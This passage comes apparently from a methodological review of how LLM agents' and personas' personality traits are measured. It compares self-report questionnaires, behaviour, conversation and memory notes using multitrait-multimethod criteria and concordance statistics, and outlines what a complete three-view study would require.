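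The .35 correlation most likely arises because the agent's self-ratings and its notes both draw on the same favourable description. If a persona prompt calls an agent "a confident and considerate colleague", the agent may rate itself high on both traits and also write notes that make it seem firm and polite. An agent with a plainer prompt would score lower on both. We have little reason to expect the traits themselves to be correlated, since people who push their own opinions aren't usually thought of as especially respectful. In the Norwegian study described in the first section, self-rated extraversion, which includes assertiveness, correlated −.02 with colleagues' ratings of agreeableness, which includes respectfulness.

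Still, the two traits could really be related in these agents. The questionnaire and the notes can't settle this, because a real relationship and a shared description would produce the same correlation of .35. Conversation is a more independent measure, and there the two traits correlate only .05. Conversation also agrees only weakly with the other measures, at .10 to .25. So the relationship seems to exist more in how the agents describe themselves than in how they talk.

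That conclusion depends on how reliable the conversation ratings are. If their reliability were .80 and the questionnaire's .90, correcting for noise would raise a correlation of .20 only to .24. If the reliability of the conversation ratings were .30 instead, the corrected correlation would be .38, and the ratings might correlate with the questionnaire about as strongly as the notes do.

Something like this shared description appears in real data from questionnaires alone. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models that answered surveys as simulated people. To check whether two scales were distinct, the researchers compared how strongly items correlated between the scales with how strongly they correlated within each scale. A ratio of .85 or more suggests that the scales measure much the same thing. On average, a model's answers reached this threshold for 67 percent of scale pairs.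 The models' written responses suggest one reason: a model reduces a detailed persona to a single tendency, such as "hardworking", and answers every related scale accordingly.

### Self-reports and behaviour in 275 personas

Zhang and colleagues built a matrix with three views in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They studied models that play a user so that developers can test an assistant, so the scores describe assigned personas. Seventy-five of the personas were fictional characters and public figures, and visitors to the Personality Database website had rated their Big Five traits by vote. The other 200 had no such ratings, and each came from a single chat in WildChat or LMSYS, two public collections.

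The researchers measured six facets from the BFI-2: assertiveness, respectfulness, productiveness, emotional volatility, intellectual curiosity and creative imagination. They used three methods:

- self-report: the persona answered 18 questionnaire items five times in different orders, and the researchers took the median score for each facet.
- scenario choices: the persona chose what to do in 30 everyday situations. Every option had a fixed score from 1 to 5, so this method needed no judge.
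- open answers: the persona described its concrete behaviour in response to 18 prompts, and an LLM judge scored the answers. For one assertiveness prompt, a 1 meant almost never stating a view, and a 5 meant pushing others towards a preferred direction and holding firm when they disagreed.

None of these is a conversation. In the open answers, the persona has to mention specific behaviour, but it is still describing itself. The views are therefore less independent of each other than a questionnaire and an observer's rating would be.

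For each persona, the researchers correlated its six self-reported facet scores with its six scores from a behavioural method. They repeated the study with different information about the persona in the prompt. The table gives the results for the 75 well-known personas, and its last column shows the range across the four models that played them.

| Information in the prompt | Median length (tokens) | Behaviour and self-report | Behaviour and community ratings |
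|---|---|---|---|
| Name and trait levels | 364 | .92 | .84 to .91 |
| Name only | 28 | .85 | .56 to .75 |
| Encyclopaedia passages without the name | 7,524 | .81 | .53 to .68 |
| Description based on quotations | 590 | .81 | .53 to .61 |
| The quotations themselves | 2,652 | .74 | .47 to .55 |

With quotations alone, the personas' behaviour matched their self-reports at .74 but the community ratings at only about .5. A model can evidently form a consistent character from a few pages of quotations without getting that character right. Some of the gap may also come from the community ratings, which are votes on broad traits and don't cover individual facets.

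A persona's behaviour can correlate with its self-report across six facets merely because both follow a pattern that most personas share. If nearly all the personas are curious and few are volatile, any persona's behaviour will correlate with any other persona's self-report. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether each persona's behaviour matched its own self-report best. They report in the main text that it did, but the results in the appendix are weaker. The persona's own self-report was the best match out of 75 in 15 percent of cases for scenario choices and 10 percent for open answers. Both figures are far above the 1.3 percent expected by chance, but in most cases at least one other persona's self-report fitted better, and for scenario choices about ten typically did.

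Calculating correlations across personas separately for each facet avoids the problem. For the 75 well-known personas, self-reports correlated .80 with scenario choices and .71 with open answers, averaged over the facets. The correlations for the chat-derived personas were lower, between .59 and .79, but still high by the standards of human psychology.

The researchers then applied the first three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria to every facet and every pair of methods. All three held in 68 percent of the tests on the well-known personas, 75 percent on WildChat and 63 percent on LMSYS. Nearly all the same-trait correlations on the well-known personas were clearly above zero, so the failures there came from poor separation between facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test in all three data sets. Creative imagination met the second criterion in only 33 percent of tests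 and the third in 18 percent. These low rates are partly to be expected, because the tests had to distinguish it from intellectual curiosity, another facet of openness.

This result is much better than the one in the invented example. If a model had given some personas flattering scores on everything, respectfulness and volatility could not have stayed so distinct. But the matrix can't show why they did, and a prompt that states a separate level for each trait would be enough to keep them distinct.

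### How accurate the self-reports were

Zhang and colleagues call the self-report an anchor because they use it as the reference when nobody has rated the persona. They justify this by reporting that, for the well-known personas, the self-report correlated .62 with the community ratings, compared with .57 for scenario choices and .52 for open answers.

The .62 correlation is an average across very different conditions. When the prompt stated the persona's traits, the self-report correlated with the community ratings at .95, but those traits came from the same ratings, so the model only had to repeat them. When the prompt gave quotations, or a description based on quotations, the correlation was about .30. If the researchers averaged these correlations as they did their others, the average without the stated-traits condition would be about .42.

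The figure of about .30 is the most relevant to the intended use, because a persona drawn from an anonymous chat resembles one drawn from quotations. A developer can't assume that the self-report is accurate there. The method can still help a developer choose between ways of describing a persona. For the well-known personas, ranking the descriptions by agreement with the self-report gave almost the same order as ranking them by agreement with the community, although this is modest support because there were only five kinds of description.

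### Correlation and concordance

Pearson correlation, the usual kind, ignores differences in spread as well as the constant gaps described in the first section. Suppose three personas rate their own assertiveness at 3, 4 and 5, and their scenario choices score 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every persona acted less assertively than it claimed. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Lin's concordance correlation, which is lower when the two sets of scores differ in their averages or in how widely they vary:

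concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + (mean of x − mean of y)²).

In the example, the covariance and both variances are 2/3, and the averages differ by 1, so the concordance is (4/3) / (7/3), or .57. If the scenario scores were 2.5, 3 and 3.5, they would also be less spread out than the self-reports. Pearson's correlation would still be 1, but the concordance would fall to .36.

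In the study, concordance was lower than correlation for both scenario choices (.75 compared with .80 on the well-known personas) and open answers (.59 compared with .71). The gap was larger for some individual facets. In the WildChat personas, self-reported respectfulness and open answers had a correlation of .79 but a concordance of .43. The personas were in nearly the same order on both measures, but their scores differed a lot in level or spread.

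Correlation is enough to find out which of several agents is most respectful, but checking whether an agent set to 4 out of 5 on respectfulness behaves like a 4 requires concordance. Concordance assumes that a 4 means the same in the agent's self-description as in the scenarios, where the people who wrote them decided which action earns a 4. A low value may therefore reflect their scoring key rather than a mismatch between the persona's behavior and its self-description.

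### Why explicit personas agree with themselves

The agreement of .74 to .92 for Zhang and colleagues' personas is far higher than the average correlation of .09 between self-reports and human ratings for Contreras's 25 default assistants. The main difference is that each persona had the same description in its prompt when it answered the questionnaire, chose between actions and wrote about its behaviour, whereas the default assistants had no such description.

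Using the same personality description in the prompt for both measures can by itself make a model's self-report and behaviour agree. If the trait level in the prompt correlates .90 with each, they will correlate .81 (.90 × .90) with each other, even if neither influences the other. Their agreement then shows that the model used its prompt both times, which is useful to know about a role-playing agent but isn't evidence that the model has dispositions of its own.

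The results for the different prompts fit this explanation. Agreement was highest when the prompt stated the traits and lowest when the model had to infer them from quotations. The amount of text mattered much less. A name only a few tokens long produced more agreement than thousands of tokens of encyclopaedia passages, presumably because the model had already learned about the character and could use a single, familiar picture of it.

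Other differences favour the personas. They vary more widely than default assistants do, which raises correlations, as the first section explained. Campbell and Fiske's best data set had a mild form of the opposite problem, because the students rated themselves so favourably that their self-ratings covered a much narrower range. The scenarios and open prompts were also written for the same six facets as the questionnaire, while Contreras's users asked about restaurants and other everyday matters.

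A written summary can further raise the agreement between self-reports and behaviour. When the model Hy3 played WildChat personas from the raw chats, its behaviour correlated .74 with its self-reports. When another model had first turned each chat into a profile, the correlation rose to between .85 and .88. Zhang and colleagues point out that a profile may gather scattered information into a usable form, but may also drop what made the person distinctive and leave a simpler character that is easier to play. Memory software writes similar summaries, so an agent that works from them could become more consistent with itself but less like the user it is supposed to represent.

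### Two methods that barely agree

The two views can disagree even when both use the same model. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) scored 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, three per user and each from a different community, on 26 characteristics, including the Big Five. The scores describe how the users came across in their posts.

The researchers analysed each post in two ways. A program compared its words with dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and GPT-4o looked for psychological patterns in the text. GPT-4o then received one set of results at a time and filled in questionnaires as if it were the post's author. The two sets of scores for the same characteristic correlated only .06 on average, and none of the 26 correlations was higher than .12. With so many posts, .06 is distinguishable from zero, but it is far too low for two measures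 of one trait. Correlations between different characteristics were about as low, so applying the second criterion reveals little.

Harry and colleagues attribute the low Pearson correlation to calibration, meaning that the two methods use the scales differently. Calibration can't explain it if one method simply scores everyone higher or spreads the scores more widely, because neither changes Pearson's correlation. Those differences would lower the concordance instead.

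As better evidence of agreement, they correlated each post's 26 scores from one method with its 26 scores from the other, and found an average correlation of .71. But this figure has the same weakness as the correlations over six facets. If both methods usually give high scores for some characteristics and low scores for others, the profiles will look alike whoever wrote the post. The rating scales also differ, with values rated from −1 to 7 and risk-taking from 1 to 5, and the published formula doesn't first put the scores on a common scale. Comparing one method's profile of a post with the other method's profile of a different post would show how much of the .71 is specific to the individual.

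The low agreement also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that only about 26 percent of the variation in the scores lies between users and the rest depends on the situation. Noise varies from post to post, as a passing mood does. If the scores were purely random, with three posts per user, the variance of the users' averages would be a third of the variance within users. Without a correction, the between-user share would then appear to be (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 percent. The reported shares run from 25 to 31 percent, and the researchers acknowledge that sampling error inflates them. The scores do contain some information, since both methods found more neuroticism in a forum about suicide than in a general one, but they contain very little about how one user differs from another.

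### What a study with all three views would need

No published study appears to measure one system by questionnaire, conversation and stored memory and then compare the three sets of trait scores. Several come close. Cho and colleagues compared questionnaires with conversations, but judges rated each conversation only for the trait its topic was meant to bring out, such as agreeableness in a disagreement with a friend. The study therefore can't show how questionnaire scores for one trait correlate with conversation scores for another. Contreras built a multitrait-multimethod matrix from his own questionnaire and the BFI-44, but both are self-reports. *Elder-Sim* (2026) gives simulated elderly people a layered memory to keep their characters steady between sessions. It records their current levels of anxiety, anger and other emotions, which would be well suited to a memory-based measure. The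 memory-exchange experiment described in the previous section changed the agents' memories but didn't use them as a separate measure of each trait.

In a complete study, researchers would first decide whose personality to measure. For an agent, they would use its self-ratings, its conversations and the notes it keeps about its own past. An assistant's notes about a user belong in a different study, where the user fills in the questionnaire and observers rate the user's side of the conversation. Each of the following steps would rule out an alternative explanation for the results.

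| Step | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Measure the same agents on the same traits in every view | The scores describe different characters or traits |
| Run each test on a fresh copy of the agent | Earlier answers influenced later ones |
| Repeat the questionnaire and conversations without the memory | The agent took its answers or manner from its notes |
| Exchange memories between agents with identical persona prompts | The prompt alone produced the agreement |
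| Hide the self-ratings and persona prompts from the raters | The raters repeated a description they had read |
| Have people rate some of the conversations and notes | The agent and an LLM judge share the same idea of a good character |
| Measure every view twice | Random noise hid real agreement |

Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be unrelated, since high correlations between them are then easy to interpret. For language models, the traits should also differ in how flattering they are. Assertiveness and respectfulness both suit an assistant, so a favourable description raises the scores on both. It would be less likely to raise the score on a trait such as a preference for routine, which is neither good nor bad.

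Removing the memory can show whether agents copy their questionnaire answers from their notes or whether a common cause shapes both. In the invented example, the developer would empty each agent's notes, repeat the questionnaire and correlate the new self-ratings with the traits scored from the old notes. If the .45 correlation for assertiveness fell to near zero, the agents had been reading their answers from the notes. If it stayed at .45, something else, most likely the persona prompt, would have to explain both the notes and the answers.

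Exchanging two agents' memories tests the effect of the notes themselves, provided that the agents have the same persona prompt and different histories. Suppose one agent has spent a month arguing with suppliers and the other a month helping schoolchildren. If the first agent describes itself as gentler after receiving the second one's notes, and raters also find it gentler, the notes have affected both its self-description and the raters' impression of it.

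Stored memory needs particularly careful scoring because some notes are self-reports. If a note reads "I am assertive", its agreement with the questionnaire means little. A note such as "told the supplier that another delay was unacceptable" records an event that a rater can judge independently. The study could score the two kinds of note separately, or hide the trait words from the raters. There is a precedent in *Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026), where models turned personality profiles into first-person life stories and an independent model tried to recover the traits from the stories alone. The researchers also masked parts of the material to check that the traits weren't being guessed from biographical details or memorised questionnaires.

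Human ratings would be the most expensive part. In Contreras's study, ratings of boldness had a reliability of .50 with around 37 ratings per model. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching .80 would take four times as many. Asking subjects whether their profile seems right is cheaper but isn't a substitute, because Matšenas and colleagues' participants found their questionnaire and chat-based profiles equally accurate even though the two sets of scores agreed only moderately.

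The study would also need many agents. In the invented example, it would take about 310 agents for the difference between .45 and .35 to be statistically significant, and about 1,300 for the difference between .40 and .35. Even the 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested would be too few. Personas are easy to produce in such numbers, but their prompts make agreement too easy. One compromise is to start many copies of the same default assistant without a persona and let each build up its own notes with different users. That would show whether memory gives the copies distinct traits, but not how one company's assistant differs from another's.

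Campbell and Fiske's original criteria have two well-known shortcomings. They compare raw correlations, which measurement error distorts, and they include no formal test of whether one correlation is really higher than another. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to fix both by estimating the correlations with the error removed and then testing each criterion. They offer this as a complement to statistical models that divide every score into a trait part and a method part. The fullest of those models often fail to reach a solution, even on data simulated to fit them.

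If the views still disagree, Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither view measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Measuring every view twice would help identify the third case, because each view would give steady scores that don't match the others. For example, an agent could have a stable opinion of its own assertiveness and a stable way of holding its ground with users, with little connection between the two.
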